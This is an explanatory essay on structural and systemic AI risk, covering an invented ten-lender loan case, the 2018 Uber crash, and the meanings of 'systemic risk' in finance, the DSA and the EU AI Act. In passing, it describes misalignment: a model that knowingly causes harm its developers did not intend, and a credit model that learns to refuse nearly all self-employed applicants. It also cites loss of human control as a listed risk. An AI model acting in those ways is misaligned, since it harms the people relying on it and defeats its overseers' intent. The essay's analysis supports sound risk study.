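# Structural and Systemic AI Risk: How to Analyse Harms That No One Intends

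## What a structural harm is and the terms needed to analyse one

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is risk that arises from how a technology and the incentives and institutions around it shape each other. It would largely remain even if any single person or firm involved behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed a structural perspective because the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse left out such cases. Their example is the European railways before 1914, which ran on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped to turn mostly defensive decisions into a general war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

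### A harm without a fault

In a simple invented case, ten lenders serve one region. Each employs loan reviewers, who read applications, phone applicants about gaps in their accounts and decide whether to lend. A vendor offers all ten lenders the same AI model, which does this work for less money. A lender that buys the model lets its reviewers go. Trained reviewers are partly a shared resource, because lenders hire them from one another and pay jointly for their training, so each lender that stops employing them leaves all ten a little worse off. Each lender saves more by switching than its own share of the loss it causes, so buying the model is the sensible choice whatever the others do. After a few years, all ten have bought it.

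A roofer earns his whole income in eight months of the year. Before the lenders adopted the model, perhaps six of the ten would have refused him and four would have lent to him. Now all ten refuse him because they use the same model. Even if the model is right about applicants exactly as often as the average reviewer was, the roofer is worse off, because he can't get a second opinion and no lender still employs anyone with the skill to review his file again. The model also has a 5% chance each year of a serious failure that would stop loan reviewing at all ten lenders at once, but the roofer is harmed even without such a failure.

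It is hard to say who is at fault. The vendor sold a product that works as described, and each lender cut its costs lawfully. If one lender had kept its reviewers, the roofer would have had one more chance at a loan, but the other nine would still have given him the same answer. Some borrowers may well gain if lenders pass on part of the saving as cheaper loans, and a real analysis would have to weigh that gain against the loss.

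### Agency and structure

Social scientists use "agency" for the capacity of people and organisations to choose and to act on their choices, and "structure" for the lasting pattern of relations, rules and resources within which they do so. They find it hard to define structure without using the word itself, as the social historian William Sewell (1992) concedes in *A Theory of Structure*. He defines it as schemas and resources that sustain each other. Schemas are the shared assumptions and procedures that people apply, such as what makes an applicant creditworthy. Resources are people, skills, money and things. Together, schemas and resources enable some actions and constrain others, and these actions tend to reproduce them, even when the people involved do not want that or do not notice it.

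Sewell also warned against treating structures like the girders of a building, as things no one can change. He argued that agents have some control over the social relations around them, though some have much more than others. The lending outcome can therefore be structural without being inevitable. The ten lenders could agree to pay for a shared pool of reviewers, which the roofer could not bring about by himself.

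Structure can explain what facts about individuals leave out. The philosopher Sally Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, borrows an example from Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides before the exam that the class will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful paper and gets the A. Her paper's quality does not fully explain the grade, because only one A was available, even if ten other students had also written original and thoughtful papers. She got it because hers was the best. A student who wants to know why there are so few As has to look at the grading rule rather than Mary's paper.

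Haslanger also uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. For example, Clyde stands up when the Queen enters the room. Her entrance is the triggering cause, which explains why he stood at that moment. The etiquette between a monarch and her subjects is the structuring cause, which explains why he stood instead of clapping or staying in his chair. At each of the ten lenders, the triggering cause of the switch was a board vote. The structuring causes were the price of the model, the wages of reviewers and the fact that each lender bore only a tenth of the damage it did to the common pool. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make much the same point about an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

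Structuring causes are easy to miss because they tend to change slowly. An LSE blog post (2023) on social causes argues that people treat slow-changing conditions as fixed and then leave them out of their explanations. In its example, someone with little money and time lives in a neighbourhood with no decent food shop and plenty of fast-food advertising. The person eats badly, and observers attribute this to the person's choices.

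### What "no one intended it" can mean

The phrase covers three claims: that nobody aimed at the harm, that nobody foresaw it, and that nobody was careless. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A doctor who prescribes chemotherapy foresees that the patient's hair will fall out, but does not aim at it and is not careless. A driver who looks at a phone and hits a cyclist did not aim at the harm and perhaps did not foresee it, but was plainly careless. In the lending case, nobody aimed at the roofer's predicament. Whether anybody foresaw it is much less clear, since any manager could have worked out in an afternoon what happens to reviewers when all ten lenders stop hiring them.

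A harm is usually considered foreseeable if a reasonable person in the actor's position would have expected it. *Foreseeability Conventions*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, sets out the complaint that the same event looks foreseeable when described in general terms but not when described in close detail. In the lending case, it was foreseeable that reviewing skills would become scarce, but not that ten lenders would refuse a roofer in March over his winter bank statements. An analyst should settle the description of the harm before asking who could have foreseen it. Otherwise, the analyst may be tempted to pick the description that gives the preferred answer.

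Negligence is a failure to take the care one owes to others, and it requires no bad intent. According to a law text from Boise State University, one difference between tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation, and criminal law is that a tort requires a wrongful act but no specific intent. Tort law also does not cover some losses, however they come about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, it does not protect a person's interest in "a favorable context in which to pursue one's purposes", which fairly describes what the roofer has lost. He would have no claim for that loss, and every lender may have taken all the care the law demands.

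Some writers also take "structural" to imply that no one was at fault. In a comment under the online essay *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that the word suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test instead depends on whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have changed the level of risk much. Suppose that all ten lenders had bought the model without testing it. Each would be negligent, but greater diligence by any one of them would have made little difference to the risk. The harm would therefore not be structural on Shah's reading, but it would be under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. Their test is more useful to an analyst, who can then look for structural causes before settling who was to blame.

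### Words for how separate actions combine

An externality is a harm or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. The noise of a neighbour's leaf blower is a small negative externality. Each lender's dismissal of its reviewers is another, because it harms the other nine lenders. An equilibrium is a situation in which no actor gains by changing its own behaviour alone. When everyone at a football ground is standing, they see about as well as they would if everyone sat, and their legs ache, but a spectator who sits down alone can't see the match. An equilibrium need not be fair, and it can be bad for everyone in it.

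A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and strengthens or dampens the original change. A thermostat, for example, dampens changes in temperature. Haslanger illustrates a strengthening loop by retelling the story of Larry and Lisa, a couple with equal talents and no prejudices about who should do what. They have a baby and cannot afford childcare. Women where they live earn on average 75% of what men earn, so it is reasonable for Lisa to be the one who cuts back on work. Because many couples reason the same way, employers come to expect that women will leave or work less, and they pay women less, which gives the next couple the same reason.

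Emergence occurs when a whole has a pattern that none of its parts has. On a crowded motorway, one driver brakes lightly, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and soon a traffic jam is moving backwards along the road while every car in it moves forwards. Nobody would find the jam by inspecting the cars one at a time. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small further change causes a large one that is often hard to undo. A canoe that leans a little will right itself, but it capsizes if it leans past a certain angle. The lending case might contain a tipping point if the region's last training course for reviewers closes once fewer than, say, three lenders send people to it. A lender that later regretted its purchase would then have nobody to hire. Whether such a threshold exists is a question of fact. A strengthening loop does not prove that there is one, since many loops level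 off.

### Four senses of "risk"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) distinguishes several technical uses of the word. Four matter here, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) gives AI examples of each.

| "Risk" as | General example | In the lending case |
|---|---|---|
| an unwanted event | Lung cancer is a risk for smokers | All ten lenders lose their loan reviewing in the same week |
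| the cause of an unwanted event | Smoking is a health risk | Ten lenders depend on one model |
| the probability of the event | The risk that smoking-related disease shortens a smoker's life is about 50% | 5% a year |
| the expected cost (probability times severity) | A 1% chance of wrong medical advice, at $500,000 a claim, makes $5,000 per consultation | 5% of the cost of a general stop to lending |

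All four senses apply to a serious failure of the model, because the failure is an event that either happens in a given year or does not. They do not all fit the roofer's loss. The lenders switched one after another, so there was no single day on which second opinions ended, and the incentives made the outcome close to certain from the start.

The causal sense still works unchanged, since an analyst can say that dependence on one model is a risk and describe how it does damage. Kasirzadeh, who is concerned with slow routes to catastrophe, uses the causal sense for illustration and leaves the others open. The event sense is usable if the analyst restates the end state as something observable by a given date, for example that in ten years no lender in the region employs an experienced reviewer. The analyst can then give it a probability, but only a rough one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy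 distinguishes the failure rate of a component with a long, well-documented record from an expert's estimate for a new type of component. Most figures for structural risks are like the expert's estimate, and the lending case has an exact 5% only because that figure is made up.

Expected cost needs the most care, because it can hide the harm of many failures happening at once. The encyclopedia's example is a factory hall with three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. One fire or maintenance error can disable all three, so the chance that they all fail is higher than the one in a billion obtained by treating them as independent. Similarly, if each of the ten lenders had its own model with an independent 5% chance of failing each year, all ten would fail in the same year about once in ten trillion years. With one shared model, they would all fail about once in twenty years.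 The expected number of lenders in trouble is half a lender a year in both cases, so multiplying it by a fixed cost per lender shows no difference. The difference appears only if ten failures together cost more than ten times as much as one. They very probably do, because when only one lender stops lending, its borrowers can normally go to another.

### Alignment and misalignment

An AI system is aligned when it acts on the goals that the people responsible for it intend, and misaligned when it acts on others. Misalignment can arise because developers train a modern system towards an objective instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. According to the trade outlet HSToday, that objective can be mis-specified, or the system can learn it incorrectly. A lender that wants reliable borrowers might have a model trained to keep defaults low, and end up with one that refuses nearly everybody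 who is self-employed. That would be misalignment, and better training might fix it. But the model in the roofer's case already does what each lender wants, and the roofer's trouble comes from ten lenders wanting the same thing at once. Alignment is a relation between a system and somebody's goals, so it doesn't settle whether many well-behaved systems would together produce a tolerable outcome. Several of the main arguments about structural risk depend on that question.

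### The order of an analysis

An analyst first decides whether a harm is accidental, malicious or structural, and works out what "systemic risk" means in the relevant law or report. The analyst then chooses whether to examine the AI model, its users or the wider system, and tests whether competition has trapped the actors and whether the outcome depends on who they are. The next steps are to judge how far the technology's course is open to choice, estimate how failures spread, distinguish abrupt from gradual paths to catastrophe, and build and check a model of the risk. The analyst considers responsibility late in the process, because it depends on most of the earlier answers, and finally checks that the claim could have turned out to be wrong.

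## Deciding whether a harm is accidental, malicious or structural

Someone has usually called a harm an accident or a misuse before an analyst looks at it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "accident risk" for harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. They use "misuse risk" for harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly with malice, such as a fraudster who automates phishing messages. They found both terms useful but thought that analysts who use them tend to look only at the last step in a chain of causes, the system that failed or the person who abused it. The remedies then address that step too, through more reliable systems, ethical guidelines for engineers and punishment for the culprit. These may all be worth having, but they don't address what made the last step likely.

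### Changing one agent at a time

Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain the difference by asking what change would have made the harm much less likely. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse imagines a malicious person with other motives or less access to the technology, while someone who thinks in terms of accidents imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both imagine changing a single agent, which would make little difference to a structural risk.

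The test is about the level of risk, but it is easily misapplied to a single event. Almost any event has somebody who could have stopped it. In July 1914, a different decision in Vienna or St Petersburg might have prevented a war that summer, which makes the war look like the work of a few men. The railway argument is about how dangerous every crisis had become. If one government had given up rapid mobilisation, its neighbours could still have mobilised quickly, and they would have faced the same all-or-nothing choice in the next crisis. Because historians disagree, the example is better for showing how to ask the question than for answering it.

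An analyst also has to decide what counts as one agent. If all the lenders in the lending case count as one agent, that agent could keep its reviewers, and the harm would no longer be structural. A workable rule is to take the smallest body that can make the decision without anyone else's consent, such as one lender's board or one government.

The vendor in the lending case is a single agent by this rule, and the test gives a mixed result for it. If the vendor had sold each lender a differently trained version of the model, the roofer might have found a lender whose version accepted him, and a fault would have been less likely to stop all ten lenders at once. The lenders would still have dismissed their reviewers. So the identical refusals depend partly on the vendor's choice, at least if no rival would have sold all ten lenders a single model instead, but the loss of reviewing skill does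 not. The analyst therefore has to separate these two harms before labelling either.

### AI's effect on structure, and structure's effect on AI

Zwetsloot and Dafoe look for causes of harm both in how AI can change the situation in which people make decisions and in how existing conditions can affect what people do with AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of AI's effect on structure is nuclear deterrence. A second-strike force is the weapons a state could still fire after a nuclear attack on it, and deterrence depends on each side believing that the other's force would survive. AI might help a state track submarines and mobile missiles by processing far more data. A rival that feared for its weapons would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would have made the resulting war more likely, even though the war itself might not involve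 any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. The result of the one-agent test depends on how many states can do the tracking. One state's restraint might reduce the danger a good deal if no other state can do it and rivals can verify the restraint, but it would not help much if several states can.

They see similar pressure in cyber operations, where many analysts worry that AI will strengthen attack more than defence, which would give states a reason to break into each other's networks first. Outside security, they mention that AI could create monopolies if it favours large companies, and reduce privacy if it makes personal data easier to collect and sell.

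To show how structure affects AI, Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, on autonomous weapons. Work knew these weapons carry a serious accident risk. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". Zwetsloot and Dafoe's most detailed example is a fatal car crash, and an official investigation makes it possible to check each step of their argument.

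### The Uber crash, link by link

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Commentators had at first blamed the car's vision.

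Uber had designed the system so that it would not brake in an emergency to soften a collision, and relied on the operator to step in. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression", which delayed any planned braking by one second so that the car would not swerve or stop violently at false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. When Volvo later simulated the crash, its car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 tests. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact.

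The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing causes, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver*, 2019). Nine months before the NTSB adopted its report, Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already traced the causes further back. In their account, the engineers turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

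To turn this way of reading a case into a procedure, an analyst can start from the harm and list each earlier event or condition that made it more likely. Investigators' findings should be used where they exist, because details change in retelling. One later account of this crash, for example, mistakenly includes a passenger's death. For each link in the chain, the analyst names one agent and estimates how far the risk of this kind of harm would fall if only that agent behaved differently. The analyst then labels the link accidental, malicious or structural, using more than one label where needed, and stops when going further back would no longer suggest anything that anyone could do.

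| Link | If only this had been different | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The system misclassified Herzberg | It might have braked or steered in time | Accident |
| The operator was looking down | She could probably have avoided or softened this crash, but other operators would still tend to stop watching | Carelessness, with a structural element |
| Uber disabled emergency braking | The risk from Uber's cars would have been much lower | A known trade-off |
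| The unit was under pressure to look good | A more cautious engineer would have faced the same pressure | Structural |
| Arizona supervised testing loosely | Testing in Arizona would have been safer, but companies might have moved it to another state | Partly structural |

The operator's lapse has a structural element because lapses like it are common. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A more attentive operator might have saved Herzberg's life without making other cars and operators much safer.

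The disabled brake is weaker evidence for a structural reading than it first seems. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking systems available again while its own system was driving, and the NTSB found that this reduced the risk. One company's decision therefore made a real difference to the safety of its own cars. The structural claim has to be that other companies across the industry, under the same competition, would make similar trade-offs, and one crash can't establish that.

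According to IEEE Spectrum, the engineers wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres at false alarms. An engineer with no career worries might have given the same reason, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. The engineers may have had this motive and also felt pressure to look good, but only the pressure supports a structural label. It is also the link with the thinnest evidence, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the chief executive's plans only as reported.

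Calling a harm accidental, malicious or structural is not a legal judgment. The NTSB does not assign fault in its investigations, and Insurance Journal reported that Arizona prosecutors had found Uber not criminally liable.

### Whether a known side effect is an accident

A harm labelled "known trade-off" in the table is neither an accident nor a misuse. Uber's engineers did not want anyone to be hurt, but the car failed to brake partly because they had designed it not to. The AI researcher David Krueger thinks that most existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss) is of this kind. He argued in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (January 2023) that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. Calling the result misuse suggests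 that someone meant harm, while calling it an accident suggests that nobody could have foreseen it. He objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two categories.

Rohin Shah, who took "structural" to mean that no one was in the wrong, disagreed about what "accident" implies. He replied in the same discussion that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but still worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push developers to be less cautious.

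Another participant, Steven Byrnes, defended the distinction for a different reason. Newcomers often assume that anyone who warns of an AI catastrophe has a villain in mind, so he wanted a term for a catastrophe that the people who switched on the system did not want. Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Byrnes later pointed out that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the US nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, assigned plenty of blame.

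Shah and Byrnes are right about ordinary usage, since engineers and investigators routinely speak of accidents without excusing anyone. But Krueger's reply to Byrnes is correct about the definition. If an accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way its makers did not intend, then a car that holds back its brakes as designed is not having one, at least at that link in the chain of events, even though the misclassification was unintended. An analyst can avoid most of this quarrel by recording separately what the system did, what its makers intended and what they knew. A reader's comment under another online essay on structural risk lists the categories that lawyers use for intent and knowledge: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one), negligence (a chance that one should have known about) and accident. "Accident or misuse" covers only the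 first and last of these, but many structural harms fall in between.

### A perspective or a category

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) treats structure as a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk, including an accident or a misuse. On this view, it makes sense to ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, and how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures, but not what share of AI risk is structural.

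They also name two groups of risk that the perspective brings out, which follow Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions. "AI risks with structural causes" include misuse, as when researchers publish language models for the sake of their reputations and other people use them to produce misinformation. In "non-AI risks partly caused by AI", the immediate cause of harm need not involve AI. For example, cheap machine-written misinformation might lead people to distrust what they read online, which later makes it harder for governments to coordinate their response to a global crisis. An analyst who searches incident records for AI systems could miss the second group, because the record of the final harm may not mention one.

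One commenter objected that even this essay was too ready to call the Uber crash an accident, since the engineers had chosen looking good over safety. Clarke largely agreed, and added that he had come to find the categories mostly an unnecessary abstraction. He wrote that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that it is unclear what it would mean for a case to be "mostly" one of them. This is a good reason to label each link instead of the whole case, because an analyst who finds an accident at one link and a structural cause at another doesn't then have to decide which the case mostly is.

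*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) builds on Clarke's split and adds a third class. "Antecedent structural causes" are pressures that exist before the dangerous system, as when a company in a race releases a model without testing it thoroughly. "Antecedent AI system causes" start from the technology, as when social media recommendation algorithms change how people behave. In the third class, "deleterious feedback loops", the structural pressures and the technology keep changing each other. Kilian separates these loops because they can drive escalation, and admits that the classification has something of a chicken-and-egg problem, since each interaction sets off others.

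The lending case could easily develop such a loop. Suppose the vendor retrains its model each year on the lenders' repayment records. The roofer would have repaid a loan, but all ten lenders refuse him, so the records contain no evidence of this. The next version of the model is therefore trained without evidence against refusing people like him, and more of them are then missing from the records used to train the version after that. If one lender approved a roofer as an experiment, it would add a single record, which the rest of the data would probably outweigh.

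Kilian's third class can overlap with the other two, because a loop contains causes that run in both directions. It is more useful as a further step in the procedure, where the analyst asks whether a link helps to recreate an earlier one. If it does, a one-off repair may not last. The framework is also very broad. Kilian classes the use of AI to design a biological weapon under antecedent AI system causes, although most people would call it misuse, and holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. An analyst who adopts the framework still needs the one-agent test to judge how much those underpinnings matter in a given case.

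### From "structural" to "systemic" in policy

Policy researchers quickly adopted the three-part division. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks as the kinds that organisations must manage, and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the last. Later schemes kept a similar category for misuse but treated structural risk in quite different ways.

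The AI Risk Repository of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is a database of risks that researchers collected from earlier frameworks. According to *The AI risk repository* (2024), one author tested a draft classification on 100 risks. Most often, the risks that did not fit were failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves, so the team added a category for them. The repository now sorts risks into seven domains, including misinformation, malicious actors and misuse, human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. None is called structural, and the domains mostly describe what goes wrong or who is hurt, so a structural case has to be filed under the harm it leads to. The lenders' loss of skilled reviewers would fit a subdomain on delegating essential decisions to AI, while the roofer's lost income might go under socioeconomic harms, so their shared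 cause would be easy to miss.

Researchers can make this worse by allowing only one label. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a language model to sort descriptions of risks into the repository's domains, with instructions to choose exactly one domain per risk. That makes the results easy to count, but the Uber crash needs several labels.

Google DeepMind, an AI developer, stayed closest to the original test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues including Allan Dafoe (2025), divides the risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match skilled people at most mental work) into four areas. In misuse, a user causes harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, as the paper defines it, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system does not know that its actions will cause harm,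 as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that it needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented them. Shah and colleagues stress that the areas overlap and do not cover everything.

Shah and colleagues chose these areas because each calls for a different kind of remedy. Access controls can stop a malicious user, while testing catches many mistakes. They leave structural risks out of their plan because each one tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't create by itself. They add that some technical work would still help. For example, if developers can train models to follow almost any target, regulators can require targets that would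 be hard to write as exact rules.

This is a reasonable division of labour for one company's technical plan, but it also shows how a risk can end up being nobody's responsibility. A developer may rightly say that it can't solve a problem alone. If every developer says so and no government or industry body takes it up, no one will work on the problem.

The DeepMind paper uses the one-agent test in its text, but its overview diagram describes structural risks as harms for which "no single agent is at fault". The two criteria can give different answers, as they do for ten lenders that all buy the model untested. Analysts who cite the paper should say which criterion they are using.

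The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It too says that the categories overlap. It defines systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy, and discusses two kinds: effects on jobs and effects on human autonomy. The early evidence available at the time showed no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. The effects on autonomy include weaker critical thinking among people who rely on AI tools and greater loneliness among a small share of AI companion app users.

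"Systemic" here describes how widely people use a technology, while "structural" describes how a harm comes about, so a risk can meet one definition without meeting the other. Suppose one company ran most of the world's companion apps and its design choices made users lonelier. The risk would be systemic because it results from widespread deployment, but it would not be structural, because the company could reduce most of it by changing its design. The pressure on Uber's engineers, by contrast, was a structural cause of harm, but the harm was not systemic because it came from a small test fleet.

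The new category also covers only one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions, because effects on jobs and autonomy are effects of AI on society. The effect of competition on how companies build AI appears in the chapter on risk management, where Bengio and colleagues warn that the pace of development can push developers to prioritise speed. They treat competition as an obstacle to managing risks instead of a source of them. A civil servant who listed the risks from the risk chapter alone would probably leave competition out.

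The change has some merit, because a statistician can track the employment of young writers from year to year, but nobody can observe what Uber's engineers would have done without competitors. However, the short list of systemic risks is not complete. Bengio and colleagues limited this edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so they left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition covered. They also note that the EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. An analyst who files a structural finding under any "systemic" heading should therefore record its cause separately, because the heading may not show it.

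## Working out which "systemic risk" a law or report means

In the EU AI Act, saying that an AI model has "systemic risk" mainly means that it is among the most capable on the market. A bank supervisor may read the same phrase to mean that the model could bring down the banks. Both uses are correct in their own field, so an analyst has to find out which one the writer means. The analyst can ask what is at risk, what causes the risk, whether the harm has to spread through connections, and who has to act.

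### The financial meaning

In finance, a systemic risk threatens the financial system as a whole. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares a 2010 EU financial regulation with newer digital laws. The regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy. The International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks) and the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates financial regulators) use a very similar definition. The failure of one small bank is not systemic in this sense if its customers can move to another.

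The three bodies judge how much an institution or market matters by its size, its links to others and whether others could replace its services. Anat Keller, Clara Martins Pereira and Martinho Lucas Pires report these criteria in a chapter of Sousa Antunes, Freitas and colleagues' *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and the Law*. The EU's legal wording does not require losses to pass from one bank to the next, although many economists describe systemic risk as a chain of losses. Keller and colleagues explain that trouble can also reach many institutions at once because they are all exposed to the same source. They warn that financial firms buy AI from a few suppliers, so a cyberattack or fault at one supplier could disrupt many firms at once.

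Financial authorities have to act on such risks, mainly by supervising the institutions they consider systemically important. When Keller and colleagues wrote in early 2023, these were almost all banks, insurers and market infrastructure, so authorities had little power to supervise AI suppliers. The EU narrowed that gap with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. The act lets supervisors directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical to finance.

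### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, uses "systemic risk" without defining it. Instead it lists four groups of risks that a platform or search engine must assess if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security
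- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being

Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, points out that the list is open-ended, so other risks can count too. Companies must carry out the assessment at least once a year, and outside auditors check their work. On Palumbo's reading, companies have some choice over which of these risks to reduce and how, under the supervision of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

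A platform can cause systemic risk in this sense even when it works as designed and nothing collapses. The harm usually spreads among users, for example when a recommendation algorithm shows a false health claim to millions of people.

### The AI Act's definition

The AI Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65), and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the full wording. The risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

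Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This makes the condition about specificity hard to apply, and Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read it:

- The kind of risk must be absent from less advanced models. Hardly any risk would qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
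- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models.
- The risk only has to come from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if ordinary models have it too. Nearly everything would qualify, including errors in plain text.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but conclude that the current law supports the reading based on the level of risk. That reading has an odd result for hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. One study they cite found hallucination rates of 40% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. If better models make fewer such errors, the risk is hardly specific to the best ones, however much harm the remaining errors do. Hacker and colleagues see only one narrow way around this, the argument that people are more likely to believe a false statement from an advanced model.

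They also object to the condition about the EU market, because harm to democracy or human dignity may not show up in prices or sales. Palumbo thinks the condition may matter little in practice. The DSA has no such wording, but both laws rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, so courts could well read them alike.

| | What is at risk | What causes the risk | Must it spread through connections? | Who must act |
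|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | The financial system and the economy that depends on it | Any shock, from inside or outside the system | Not in the EU's legal wording, but economists usually describe a chain of losses or a shared exposure | Financial authorities and the firms they supervise |
| DSA, Article 34 | Rights, elections, public health, minors and other interests | The design, operation or use of a very large platform or search engine | It usually spreads among users | The platform or search engine |
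| AI Act, Article 3(65) | The EU market, health, safety, security, rights and society | The capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models | It must be able to spread from the model to products built on it | The model's provider |

### How the Act classifies a model

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the providers of models "with systemic risk". A provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market. Classification usually starts with the number of floating-point operations used to train the model. Each operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion)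 of these operations. About 25 models had passed this threshold by 2025, according to *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025).

The provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, as the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Recital 112* page shows. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In deciding this, it considers, among other things, the model's size, training data, autonomy and reach. Carey gives 10,000 registered business users as one indicator of reach.

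Once a model is classified as having systemic risk, Article 55 requires its provider to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level". The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces these duties.

A recital is an introductory passage that helps readers interpret a law but creates no duties of its own. Recital 110 says that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. Its examples include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons development, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and bias. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page ends the list with a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", which is the closest the recital comes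 to the financial meaning.

### Whether capability is enough

Lawyers disagree about whether a model must pose a systemic risk before the Act can classify it as having one. Article 51 says that a model qualifies if it meets "any" of the Article's conditions, and high-impact capability is one of them. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, likewise says that a model qualifies if it is one of the most advanced at the time or has an equivalent impact.

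Hacker and colleagues argue that the model must also pose a risk that meets the definition in Article 3(65). Otherwise the Act would cover a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards, even though it posed no systemic risk.

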